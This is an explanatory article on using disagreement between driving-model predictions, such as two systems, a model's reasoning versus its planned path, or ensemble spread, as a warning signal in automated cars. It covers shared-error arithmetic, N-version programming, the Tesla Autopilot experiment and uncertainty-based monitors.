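# Disagreement Between Model Predictions as a Warning Signal in Automated Driving

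## What a disagreement warning is and how it fits into an automated car

An automated car predicts, many times a second, where it should be over the next few seconds. A disagreement warning is an alarm that sounds when two such predictions should match but do not. The predictions can come from two driving systems that receive the same camera images, or from one model that outputs both a planned path and a written reason for it. The car can measure the gap between them without knowing the correct answer, which is useful because a car on the road has no record of what a perfect driver would do next. Experiments are needed to determine whether a large gap means danger.

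### From sensors to steering

The driving loop starts with cameras and, on many vehicles, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Software turns the sensor data into a plan, a controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands, the car moves, and the sensors record a slightly different scene. The plan is usually a trajectory, a series of timed positions that gives the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) represents it as a list of points, (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, with one for each future time step. Alpamayo, a family of open driving models from the chipmaker NVIDIA, outputs 64 points at 0.1-second intervals, covering 6.4 seconds of driving (NVIDIA, *LLM Info*, 2026).

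An automated car follows only the start of each plan before a new one replaces it. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) uses an Alpamayo model that produces ten plans a second, so the car follows each plan for about one point. A warning helps only if it comes before the car reaches the dangerous part of the plan.

Engineers have traditionally built the software in modules. A perception module finds lanes, vehicles and people; a prediction module estimates where the others will go; and a planning module chooses the trajectory. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) explains that this design lets engineers trace a fault to the module that caused it, but also lets early errors pass to later modules and grow. If the perception module mistakes a cyclist for a signpost, the prediction module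 treats the cyclist as stationary, and the planning module may choose a trajectory into the cyclist's path.

An end-to-end model replaces the chain with a single neural network that maps sensor input to a trajectory or directly to control commands. It learns by imitating recorded driving, or by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good ones. The network's internal numbers have no labels such as "cyclist", so an engineer has little to inspect when a trajectory goes wrong. This is one reason to compare the trajectories that two systems produce, which requires no access to the inside of either system.

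Some commercial designs fall between these two types. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes a network that the company can train end to end but that also outputs explicit descriptions of objects and road layout. Waymo uses those outputs to check the car's decisions while it drives.

A vision-language-action (VLA) model adds language to the end-to-end approach. Its core is a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and generates text. A second component turns the core's internal representation into driving actions. Hu and colleagues write this as a = H(F(x)), where x is the input (camera images, instructions and the car's own speed), F is the vision-language model, H is the second component and a is the action. Such a model can follow instructions like "turn left at the next intersection", and many also output stated reasoning,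 the text that explains a decision. Yu and colleagues give the example "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane." NVIDIA calls this kind of text Chain of Causation.

Hu and colleagues divide VLA designs into single-system designs, where the vision-language model produces the actions itself, and dual-system designs, where it supplies slower guidance to a fast conventional planner. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives a practical reason for the dual-system design: vision-language models reason well about unusual scenes but are too slow for real-time control and understand space poorly.

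A disagreement check can compare two outputs of a VLA model that ought to agree, its reasoning and its driving plan. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the paper on the first model in NVIDIA's Alpamayo family, describes reinforcement learning that aligns the two. This training makes mismatches rarer, but any particular plan may still conflict with the reasoning. The published Alpamayo models are too large to run in a car. NVIDIA intends them as teacher models for smaller onboard models, and expects the first production vehicles with the smaller models around late 2026 or early 2027. Findings about the large models may not apply unchanged to the smaller ones.

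### A worked example

A disagreement signal measures how much two predictions that should match differ at a given moment. It can be a number or a yes/no result. Suppose a car approaches a dark patch on the road at 10 metres per second. The primary system, which drives the car, plans to keep to the centre of the lane. The secondary system, which runs alongside it for comparison, plans to swerve left. After one, two and three seconds, the second plan is 0.3, 1.2 and 2.1 metres to the left of the first, an average gap of 1.2 metres. If the designer has set the alarm threshold at 1 metre, the alarm sounds.

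The number does not show which plan is faulty. If the patch is a lost tyre, the primary system is about to hit it. If it is a shadow, the primary system is right and the swerve could put the car in front of oncoming traffic. If it is a flattened cardboard box and the next lane is empty, both plans are safe and the alarm reflects only a difference in driving style. If a child is running out from the left, the car should brake, which neither plan does.

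Agreement between two systems also doesn't prove that their plans are safe. Two systems that have learned from similar recordings may both mistake a pale trailer for sky and plan the same path into it, leaving no gap between their plans.

The size of a disagreement also depends on how it is measured. If the second system keeps the lane but slows to 8 metres per second, the two planned positions are 6 metres apart after three seconds, far more than in the swerve, even though there is no sideways gap. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares a planner's trajectory with an expert driver's. Because plain distance mixes sideways error with differences in speed or timing, the study also measures sideways gaps above 1 metre and final headings that differ by more than 10 degrees. Heading disagreements were rare on straight roads and common in turns, so a raw count of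 disagreements partly reflects the shape of the road.

Yu and colleagues measured how often disagreement coincides with error. They took 100 Alpamayo plans whose stated reasoning was sound, and annotators judged whether each plan carried out the stated manoeuvre and whether driving it would create a hazard. Of the 26 plans that did not match their reasoning, 7 (27%) were unsafe, compared with 2 (3%) of the 74 that did. A mismatch is therefore informative, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for danger. With only nine unsafe plans in the sample, the size of the difference is uncertain.

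### What a car can compare

The example above compares two independent systems, as *Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2017) did with Tesla's Autopilot and a separately trained network.

Another option is to draw several outputs from one model, or from several trained copies of it, and treat a wide spread as a sign of uncertainty. However, *Mimir* (2025) notes that training several models makes deployment much more expensive.

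With a VLA model, the car can compare the trajectory with the stated reasoning, a property called reasoning-trajectory consistency.

Finally, it can check a learned planner's trajectory against rules. Waymo does this with an onboard layer that tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law.

Checking a plan against rules is an unusual comparison because it tests the planned path against a set of limits rather than another path. A violation therefore points to a fault in the planner, provided that the rules are right and, less obviously, that the car has located the objects around it correctly. Waymo calls its checking layer independent, but in its earlier description the component that generates trajectories also produces signals for validating them, so the plan and the check seem to share at least part of their processing.

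### Who has to respond

Once an alarm sounds, a person or the system must act on it. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an association of vehicle engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, by the roles it assigns to the human and the system. The response to an alarm is quite different at Levels 2, 3 and 4.

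At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and supervise at all times. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, summarizes this in its plain-language guide *Levels of Automation* as "You drive, you monitor." A disagreement warning at this level goes to a driver who should already be watching. Under the SAE standard, a system that only alerts the driver does not change the driver's role. If the two predictions agree but are both wrong, the driver still has to notice the problem without a warning.

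At Level 3 the system does all the driving within set conditions, and the human may stop supervising but must stay ready to respond to a takeover request. Under the standard, the request should come early enough for a proper response. Atakishiyev and colleagues estimate that the whole handover takes a few seconds, about the length of a planned trajectory. A disagreement over the far end of the plan might leave a person enough time to take over, but a disagreement over the next second does not.

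At Level 4 the car must carry out its own fallback and reach what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, for instance by pulling over and stopping. It cannot rely on a passenger, who may be asleep, to choose between two conflicting plans, so the designer must decide beforehand what the car does. The level applies to the feature in use, not to the vehicle as a whole. One car could offer Level 4 on the motorway and Level 2 in town, and the same alarm would then need different responses during a single trip.

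### Counting right and wrong alarms

A false alarm is an alarm that goes off when nothing is wrong, and a miss is a real problem that sets off no alarm. The invented counts below cover 1,000 short stretches of driving.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real problem | 15 | 5 (misses) | 20 |
| No problem | 45 (false alarms) | 935 | 980 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 15 of 60, or 25%. Recall is the share of real problems that raise an alarm, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 0.375. Accuracy is a poor measure when problems are rare. This monitor classifies 950 of the 1,000 stretches correctly, while a monitor that never raised an alarm would classify 980 correctly.

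Precision also depends on how often problems occur. On quieter roads, where 10,000 stretches contain 20 problems instead of 1,000, the same monitor still catches 15 of them. But at the same error rate it raises about 458 false alarms, so precision falls to roughly 3%. A test set full of difficult scenes therefore makes a warning look more trustworthy than it would be on an ordinary commute.

Both measures also depend on what counts as a "real problem", which studies define differently. The best monitor that Yu and colleagues built raised 25 alarms on their 100 plans. Of these alarms, 21 flagged plans that did not match their reasoning, and 7 flagged unsafe plans. The monitor's precision is therefore 84% if the aim is to find mismatches and 28% if the aim is to find unsafe plans.

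### Warning during a drive and searching afterwards

The same comparison can also run later on recordings. Fridman and colleagues intended it to be used offline to discover unusual cases for training, and online to bring the human back when needed. Waymo runs a separate system for each job. Its validation layer checks trajectories in the moving car, while a model called the Critic goes through driving logs and flags poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives to the flagged events, trains the driving model on them and tests the result in simulation before release. NVIDIA proposes something similar for Alpamayo, in which developers compare the smaller model in the car with a large reference model.

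Searching recorded drives for disagreements is much easier than warning about them on the road. The search doesn't have to finish in a fraction of a second, the second prediction can come from a model too large to run in a vehicle, and the recording shows what happened next. A false alarm in a log wastes a little of a reviewer's time, but on the road it can distract a driver or cause needless braking in traffic. A precision of 25% might therefore be very good for a search through millions of miles of recordings but intolerable for warnings during a drive. However, searching logs can prevent harm only through later versions of the software.

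## Choosing a second prediction that fails differently

Comparing two predictions reveals an error only when the error is in one and not the other. A designer choosing a second prediction therefore has to consider when it is wrong, as well as how often.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose system A errs in a fraction p of scenes and system B in a fraction q. If their errors are independent, a mistake by A makes a mistake by B neither more nor less likely, and both err in a fraction p × q of scenes. In general, the fraction is

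P(both err) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 for independent errors and rises towards 1 as the two systems err on the same scenes.

Suppose systems A and B each err in 1% of scenes. If their errors are independent, both err in 1 scene out of 10,000, so B errs in 1% of the scenes where A does. If their errors have a correlation of just 0.2, both err in about 21 scenes out of 10,000, so B errs in about 21% of the scenes where A does. Each system is as accurate as before, but comparing their predictions may now miss about a fifth of A's errors.

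Arguments for redundancy often ignore correlation between failures. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) considers two sensing channels that each fail with probability p and concludes that they fail together with probability p². It puts the human probability of a crash at about 2 in 100,000. Two channels that each failed at that rate would fail together about 4 times in 10 billion, provided their failures were independent.

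Comparing two predictions misses a joint error only when both are wrong in a similar way. If a car should stop for debris, but prediction A has it driving over the debris and prediction B has it swerving into oncoming traffic, the large difference between them reveals the error. When the question has a yes or no answer, such as whether an object is in the lane, two wrong answers are always the same, so the comparison misses every joint error.

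### Two networks and 50,000 photographs

Alongside their Tesla experiment, Fridman and colleagues tested the idea on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They ran two image-recognition networks on 50,000 images, with ResNet-50 as the primary system and VGG-16 as the secondary. ResNet-50 chose the wrong category for 25.2% of the images and VGG-16 for 29.0%, and the two networks disagreed on 23.3%.

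The researchers then calculated what would happen if a human labelled every image on which the two networks disagreed, assuming that the human was always right. The error fell from 25.2% to 10.7%. Labelling an equally large random sample would have reduced it only to 19.3%, so disagreement was a much better way to find errors than random selection. Combining the networks' outputs without a human reduced the error only to 24.4%.

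The published percentages are enough to work out how the errors overlapped.

| Outcome | Share of images | Do the networks disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 66.0% | No |
| Only ResNet-50 wrong | 5.0% | Yes |
| Only VGG-16 wrong | 8.8% | Yes (false alarm) |
| Both wrong, different answers | 9.5% | Yes |
| Both wrong, same answer | 10.7% | No (miss) |

If ResNet-50 and VGG-16 erred independently, both would be wrong on 7.3% of images (0.252 × 0.290). Both were actually wrong on 20.2%, and they gave the same wrong answer on 10.7%, which alone exceeds the 7.3% expected for all joint errors. VGG-16 was wrong on four out of five of the images that ResNet-50 got wrong.

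The comparison still caught 57.6% of ResNet-50's errors, largely because ImageNet's 1,000 categories let two models be wrong in different ways. If the two models had given the same wrong answer whenever both were wrong, the comparison would have caught only the errors ResNet-50 made alone, which occurred on 5.0% of images and made up a fifth of its errors. Deciding whether to brake is closer to that case than to ImageNet because there are fewer ways to be wrong.

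Fridman and colleagues were surprised that two networks with similar designs and the same training data "do not fail the same way". The breakdown supports the weaker claim that the networks often fail on the same images but give different wrong answers about half the time. In an earlier version of the paper, they also claimed that disagreement, with human supervision, was enough to improve accuracy "arbitrarily". They dropped that word from the version published in 2019. However careful the human is, the error in this experiment cannot fall below 10.7%, because the human never sees the images on which both networks give the same wrong answer.

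### Independent programmers, shared mistakes

Software engineers ran into the same problem decades earlier. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, a computer runs all the versions, and a voter takes the majority answer. If there are only two versions and they disagree, there is no majority. Avizienis (1990) points out in *Software Fault Tolerance* that two versions can detect a disagreement but cannot resolve it. The same is true of a car with two driving systems. The flap controls of the Airbus A310 airliner used two programs running on different processors, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart.

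Algirdas Avizienis, who led the method's development at UCLA, based it on the "fundamental conjecture" that programmers who work independently will rarely introduce identical faults. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the stronger assumption that the versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each version passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million random inputs.

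The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. In one of the subtler shared faults, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision.

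Avizienis dismissed the result as a measure of Knight and Leveson's "casual programming process and their classroom programmers". He argued that the UCLA method requires strict isolation between teams and a specification that leaves out how to solve the problem, and he recommended deliberate differences in algorithms, languages and tools. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that they had isolated their programmers just as strictly, and that the shared failures involved versions from both universities, 3,000 miles apart. UCLA had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures coincided, and faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. A NASA study of 20 programs, built by a method close to UCLA's, also found that failures were not independent.

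Knight and Leveson had the better evidence on the narrow question of independence, but they did not conclude that diversity is useless. In their data, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for a single version to 0.00004 for a majority vote of three, a reduction by a factor of about 17. If the versions had failed independently, the factor would have been more than 400.

Programs written by AI coding agents also tend to fail on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same missile specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of those programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the agent, the model or the language did not remove the correlation.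 Many programs drew a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for more than half of the failures by individual programs. The worst trio still failed on 419 inputs because its programs shared a fault.

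### Why hard scenes correlate errors

An explanation from 1985, by Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee, needs no contact between the programmers at all. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, set it out as follows. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of an input x, meaning the probability that a newly written program fails on it. Two programs written without any contact both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs, the probability of joint failure is

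E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the product we would expect if the failures were independent. The second term is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

In an invented example, 99% of driving scenes are easy, and each model errs in 0.1% of them. The other 1% have low sun in the camera, and each model errs in 50% of them. Each model then errs in about 0.6% of all scenes. If their errors were independent, both would err in about 36 scenes per million. But in low sun the second model shares half of the first model's errors, compared with one in a thousand in easy scenes. Both therefore err in about 2,500 scenes per million, 70 times as many, and nearly all of those scenes have low sun. The check is weakest in the scenes where errors are most common.

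The solution is to choose a second system for which different scenes are hard. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the model by giving each development method its own difficulty function. The covariance between the two functions then replaces the variance. If the scenes that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative, and joint failures are rarer than they would be if the systems failed independently. Low sun, for example, impairs a camera but not a radar.

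### Shared errors in driving perception

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) measured overlapping errors in object detectors, the networks that draw a box around each vehicle or person in an image and label it. The study used 2,000 images per camera from the driving simulator CARLA. One detector, YOLOv8n, was wrong on 19.4% of objects, counting missed objects and false detections. The table below, calculated from the paper's results, shows the effect of pairing YOLOv8n with another detector.

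| Second detector | Both wrong | Only one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n on a camera 30 cm to the left | 15.5% | 7.8% |
| SSD | 15.3% | 12.2% |
| YOLOv11n (same family) | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| RetinaNet | 10.0% | 13.8% |
| RT-DETR | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| FCOS | 7.8% | 19.3% |

A second camera beside the first, or a newer model from the same family, still shared most of its errors with the original. FCOS, which has a different architecture, shared roughly half as many as either of them. SSD's architecture also differs from YOLOv8n's, but those two shared as many errors as the two YOLO models did, perhaps because SSD was the weakest detector in the study. If the second system errs often, its errors will coincide with the first system's more often, even if the correlation between them is low.

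The right-hand column shows a drawback of pairing detectors that fail differently. With FCOS, the detectors disagreed about roughly one object in five, more than twice as often as the two YOLO models. Some of those disagreements expose errors by the primary detector, and the rest are false alarms caused by the second one. These figures come from one simulated town. They also concern objects rather than trajectories, and two planners might miss the same distant van and still both drive safely.

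### What to vary

A designer can make two predictions differ in several ways. The computing requirements in this table are for the moving car and exclude training.

| What differs | Errors it can expose | Extra computing | What usually stays shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Gaps in one system's recordings, such as an unfamiliar type of junction | A second model | Sensors and hard scenes |
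| Architecture | Quirks in how one network processes an image | A second model, possibly a smaller one | Training data and the camera image |
| Sensors | Glare, darkness or dirt that affects one sensor | Processing for the second sensor, plus its hardware | Clocks, calibration and upstream software |
| Objective | Bad habits that one training goal rewards, such as copying drivers who follow too closely | A second model, or a second output from one model | Inputs, and often training data |
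| Learned planner against rules | Plans that break an explicit limit, such as leaving the road | Little for the check itself | The list of detected objects |

Architecture is the easiest of these to change, because a developer can train an existing design on recordings they already have. The two ImageNet networks differed in architecture, yet the second shared four-fifths of the primary network's errors. A smaller second network needs less computing power, and Fridman and colleagues ran theirs on a compact onboard computer in their Tesla. But a less accurate network also causes more false alarms.

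Two VLA models may also share errors because they are built on vision-language models, and language models from different developers make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of tests and 60% on another, at least about double the rate expected by chance. The rate was higher for models that shared a developer or base architecture. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested simple classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to judge whether a statement is true. Two such classifiers made the same wrong judgment on 8.4% of statements when their models came from one family and on 8.9% when they came from different families. Buying the second model from another company may therefore reduce shared errors less than one would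 expect.

Predictions from different sensors can fail differently because the sensors work in physically different ways. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) gives the example of bad weather, which degrades both cameras and lidar. The camera may miss a real object, while the lidar may report a "ghost" because its pulses reflect off particles in the air. These errors differ, so comparing the two outputs can still reveal a problem.

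Physically different sensors can still fail together through the parts they share. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that radar keeps measuring distance when the sun blinds a camera, but that software can freeze or delay the data before the car combines it. Calibration faults can shift the measured positions of objects while every sensor appears to work normally. The neural networks that interpret the data may also fail together. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) finds correlated errors in networks that read the same sensor, and warns against assuming that networks reading different sensors fail independently.

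An easier option is to run the same software again on a slightly altered input. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment that did this with the missile programs. After a failure, the chance that a program failed again on the altered input ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. Small changes therefore expose errors that depend on the exact input, such as a detection that flickers from one frame to the next, but not a consistent error in how the software interprets the scene.

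Rules differ most from a learned planner, because nobody trains them on recordings of human driving. They can also be simple enough for an engineer to inspect. But if they use the primary system's list of objects, they can expose only planning errors. Giving them a separate list, from a radar for instance, would extend the check to perception errors, but would require processing data from a second sensor.

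### Measuring a candidate pair

Since labels such as "different architecture" predict so little, a designer has to run both systems on the same scenes with known answers and count the joint errors. The raw rate of agreement is misleading. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) points out that two independent models with 90% accuracy already agree on at least 81% of cases by chance. A measure called error consistency corrects for this:

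κ = (c_obs − c_exp) ÷ (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of cases where both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. The score is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when they overlap completely. The ImageNet pair scores about 0.65.

A disagreement alarm misses joint errors only when they look alike, but error consistency treats all joint errors the same. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) uses a second measure, misclassification agreement, which measures how often two systems choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, corrected for chance. For trajectories, a designer could count the scenes where both plans are unsafe and the gap between them stays below the alarm threshold. Separate counts for night, rain and low sun matter because an average over ordinary driving would hide the hard scenes.

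Testing whether two systems err independently takes more data the better the systems are. If each errs in 1% of scenes and their errors are independent, 100,000 labelled scenes contain only about ten joint errors. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could justify assuming independence at the failure rates life-critical software requires. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* describes a similar limit for cars. Its target is one accident caused by a sensing error per billion hours, and checking that directly would mean recording 3.3 million cars for a year. A test of realistic size can therefore reveal that two systems share too many errors, but not confirm that they share almost none.

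## Comparing the driving outputs of two or more models

The best-known real-road test of a disagreement check between two driving models is the Tesla experiment by Fridman and colleagues, who also ran the ImageNet comparison.

### Tesla's Autopilot and a second network

The primary system was the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot, which used Mobileye's vision technology. The researchers could not inspect its software, but they could record its steering angle. The secondary system was a small neural network that turned video from a forward-facing camera into a steering angle. Its training data came from about 45 million video frames, recorded over 420 hours in which Autopilot controlled a fleet of 16 Teslas.

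Most of that driving was straight ahead, so a network trained on all of it would have learned to steer too little. Fridman and colleagues therefore capped the number of frames at each steering angle, which left about 100,000 for training and 50,000 for validation. They also tried five ways of preparing the video. The network was most accurate when its input was the change in the image over three successive spans of ten frames, which together captured a second of motion.

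The network learned to reproduce Autopilot's own steering angles, so it is closer to an imitation of the primary system than to an independent driver. It has probably learned Autopilot's regular mistakes too. A disagreement mainly indicates that Autopilot is steering differently from how it usually does in similar scenes.

The disagreement function compares the two steering angles in every frame. It limits both to the range from −10 to +10 degrees, so that 25 degrees counts as 10, and divides them by 10. It then adds up the differences over 30 frames, which is one second of video:

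D = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |a₃₀ − b₃₀|

Here a is Autopilot's adjusted angle and b is the network's. The alarm threshold is 10. The formula ignores the sign of each difference, but the paper does not specify whether the function does. If the signs counted, a gap to the left could cancel an equal gap to the right.

A total of 10 over 30 frames is an average of one-third per frame. Each unit is 10 degrees, so the alarm requires an average gap of about 3.3 degrees for one second. A steady gap of 5 degrees triggers it in two-thirds of a second, and a gap of 10 degrees triggers it in one-third. A single odd frame cannot trigger it, because the largest possible difference in one frame is 2.

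Because the function is so simple, it misses some disagreements. If Autopilot steers 12 degrees to the left and the network steers 40, the function treats the two angles as identical. It also ignores speed. If Autopilot holds its lane but fails to brake for a stopped lorry, the steering angles may still match, and the function would then detect no disagreement.

### What the 90.4% measures

Fridman and colleagues tested whether the function could recognise that a disengagement was near. A disengagement occurs when the driver takes over from Autopilot or the system hands control back. The dataset contained 6,500 of them. The researchers defined a disengagement period as the five seconds before the event and the one second after it. They sampled windows evenly from these periods and from ordinary driving, and counted false alarms and misses at different thresholds. The lowest mean error was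 0.096, at a threshold of 10. Subtracting this from 1 gives the paper's headline figure of 90.4%.

The figure is thus the share of windows classified correctly in an artificial mix of half disengagement windows and half ordinary ones. On the road, disengagement periods are much rarer. If all 6,500 fall within the 420 hours, they take up about 11 hours, or 2.6% of the driving. If the function misses 9.6% of disengagement windows and gives false alarms in 9.6% of ordinary ones, it would raise about 23 correct alarms and 94 false ones in 1,000 one-second windows, a precision of about 20%.

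Even the 90.4% may be somewhat too high. The researchers report the error at the threshold that minimised it, and they do not describe checking that threshold on a separate set of drives. The period to be recognised also includes the one second after each disengagement. By then the driver may already be steering, so a gap in that second may reflect the driver's correction and come too late to be a warning.

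It is also unclear what a disengagement represents. In the abstract, Fridman and colleagues write that the system predicted 90.4% of the disengagements "labeled by human as challenging", but in the body of the paper they describe no such selection. They use all 6,500 disengagements and assume that each one marks a scene that a human handled better. This mismatch appears in both the earlier version and the one published in 2019. A driver may take over simply to leave the motorway, and an inattentive driver may fail to take over when it matters. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that steering disagreement rises around disengagements, but it does not measure how often disagreement precedes danger.

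Fridman and colleagues also built a version that ran in a moving Tesla Model S. A webcam on the dashboard fed a compact NVIDIA computer, and a 23-inch screen above the centre console displayed both steering commands. When the commands disagreed severely, the words "disagreement detected" appeared in red. The delay from camera to screen was less than 200 milliseconds, not counting the driver's reaction time. After a demonstration in evening rush hour, they wrote that the system seemed reliable and helped to warn the driver several times. They did not measure driver outcomes, such as reaction times, successful takeovers or near misses, and they had no comparison drives without the display.

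### Several answers from one model

Many researchers measure the spread of several outputs from a single design instead of developing a second system. There are three common ways to obtain these outputs.

A deep ensemble consists of several copies of the same network, each trained on the same data but from different random starting values, so the copies end up with different internal settings. Training pushes them towards the same answers in familiar scenes, but they can disagree in unfamiliar ones. However, some of their disagreement is due to chance. *PRISM* (2026) repeated the training of existing planners and found that the results varied considerably from run to run, especially the collision rates.

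Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, which discourages the network from relying too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. If they leave it on, the network produces a slightly different output each time it processes the same image, and the car can run it many times to see how much the outputs vary.

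Some planners produce varied trajectories by design. A diffusion planner starts with random numbers and refines them step by step into a trajectory that suits the scene. Different starting numbers give different trajectories, so the car's computer can sample as many as time allows.

All three methods produce a set of paths, and the simplest measure of their spread is the variance of the endpoints:

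s² = (1/M) × Σ [(xₘ − x̄)² + (yₘ − ȳ)²]

M is the number of paths, xₘ and yₘ are the forward and leftward positions at the end of path m, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages of those positions.

Suppose that three paths end after three seconds at these points:

| Path | Metres forward | Metres left |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0 |
| B | 33 | 0 |
| C | 27 | 3 |
| Average | 30 | 1 |

The squared forward differences from the average are 0, 9 and 9, with a mean of 6. The squared sideways differences are 1, 1 and 4, with a mean of 2. Adding the two means gives a variance of 8 square metres. Its square root, about 2.8 metres, is a typical distance from the average endpoint. Three-quarters of the variance comes from the forward direction, so the paths differ more in speed than in steering.

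The copies in an ensemble usually share their training data, architecture and sensors. With Monte Carlo dropout or sampling, all the paths also come from the same network. The paths may therefore all be wrong together, and whether their spread is still useful depends on which failures the car needs to detect.

### Early success in a simple simulator

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested ensembles and dropout on DAVE-2, an NVIDIA lane-keeping network that is older and much simpler than today's planners. The tests took place in a simulator, on closed tracks, at 30 miles per hour.

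The researchers trained their networks on more than 32,000 images of sunny driving. They used existing recordings of simulated drives containing 265 failures in which the car left the road. Some drives had rain, fog, snow or darkness, which were absent from the training images. Others were in sunshine, with a deliberately faulty DAVE-2 driving the car. To set the alarm threshold, the researchers measured how much the outputs varied in normal sunny driving and chose a level that this variation would rarely exceed. They then checked the one-second windows one, two and three seconds before each failure.

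| Method | Recall 1 s before | Recall 2 s before | Recall 3 s before | Precision | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% | 97% | 84% | 71–81% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 99% | 84% | 89–100% | 17.7 ms |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 98% | 95% | 83% | 34–39% | 13.6 ms |
| Dropout, 128 runs | 97% | 89% | 80% | 34–39% | 46.9 ms |

An ensemble of five networks detected 84% of the failures three seconds ahead, which is about 40 metres of road at 30 miles per hour. It also took less time than any of the dropout versions, because dropout has to run the network dozens of times, while the five networks can run at the same time. Dropout used less memory, but a DAVE-2 network takes up only about 5 megabytes, so storing five is easy. Five copies of a large modern planner would take far more memory.

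The ensemble also did better than SelfOracle, a monitor that measures only how unfamiliar the camera image is. SelfOracle's recall three seconds ahead was 64%. All the ensembles were weakest in moderately bad weather, where the five-copy version detected 70% of failures three seconds ahead, compared with 100% in extreme weather. A slightly unfamiliar scene may make the car fail without making the copies disagree much.

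The high precision deserves more caution than the recall. Grewal and colleagues counted false alarms in three sunny drives, one for each group of tests, and they appear to have used the same drives to set the threshold. They also ran the ensembles on recordings of other networks driving, so the experiment did not test how well an ensemble monitors its own driving. The road had no traffic, and there is usually one right way to keep to a lane, so disagreement is easier to interpret there than at a busy junction.

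### Weaker results on current planners

In real traffic, the spread of the paths is a much poorer guide. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on UniAD and VAD, two end-to-end planners that plan three seconds ahead. The tests used nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives, and labelled a plan as a collision if it came within a metre of another road user, which about 8% of the plans did.

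The researchers then measured how well each disagreement signal ranked colliding plans above safe ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colliding plan gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Random scores would give an AUROC of 50%.

| Signal | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint variance of five ensemble copies | 59.9% | 62.7% |
| Endpoint variance of four dropout runs | 64.0% | not tested |
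| Collision rule applied to one planner | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| Vote on the collision rule by five copies | 81.5% | 70.0% |
| Learned collision monitor | 90.3% | 90.7% |

The endpoint variance was only slightly better than chance. Ten dropout runs raised the result for UniAD from 64.0% to 66.7%. In a separate set of simulated dangerous situations, dropout scored 50.4%, no better than guessing.

The collision rule did better because it takes the surroundings into account. It compares the planned path with the planner's predicted paths for other road users, and gives a score above zero if they come too close. In the ensemble version, each of the five copies applies the rule to its own plan and predictions, and the score is the fraction of copies that find a collision. Most of the ensemble version's success comes from the rule, since a single planner did about as well as five. The learned monitor,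 a small network that uses one planner's internal data and predicted paths, performed best.

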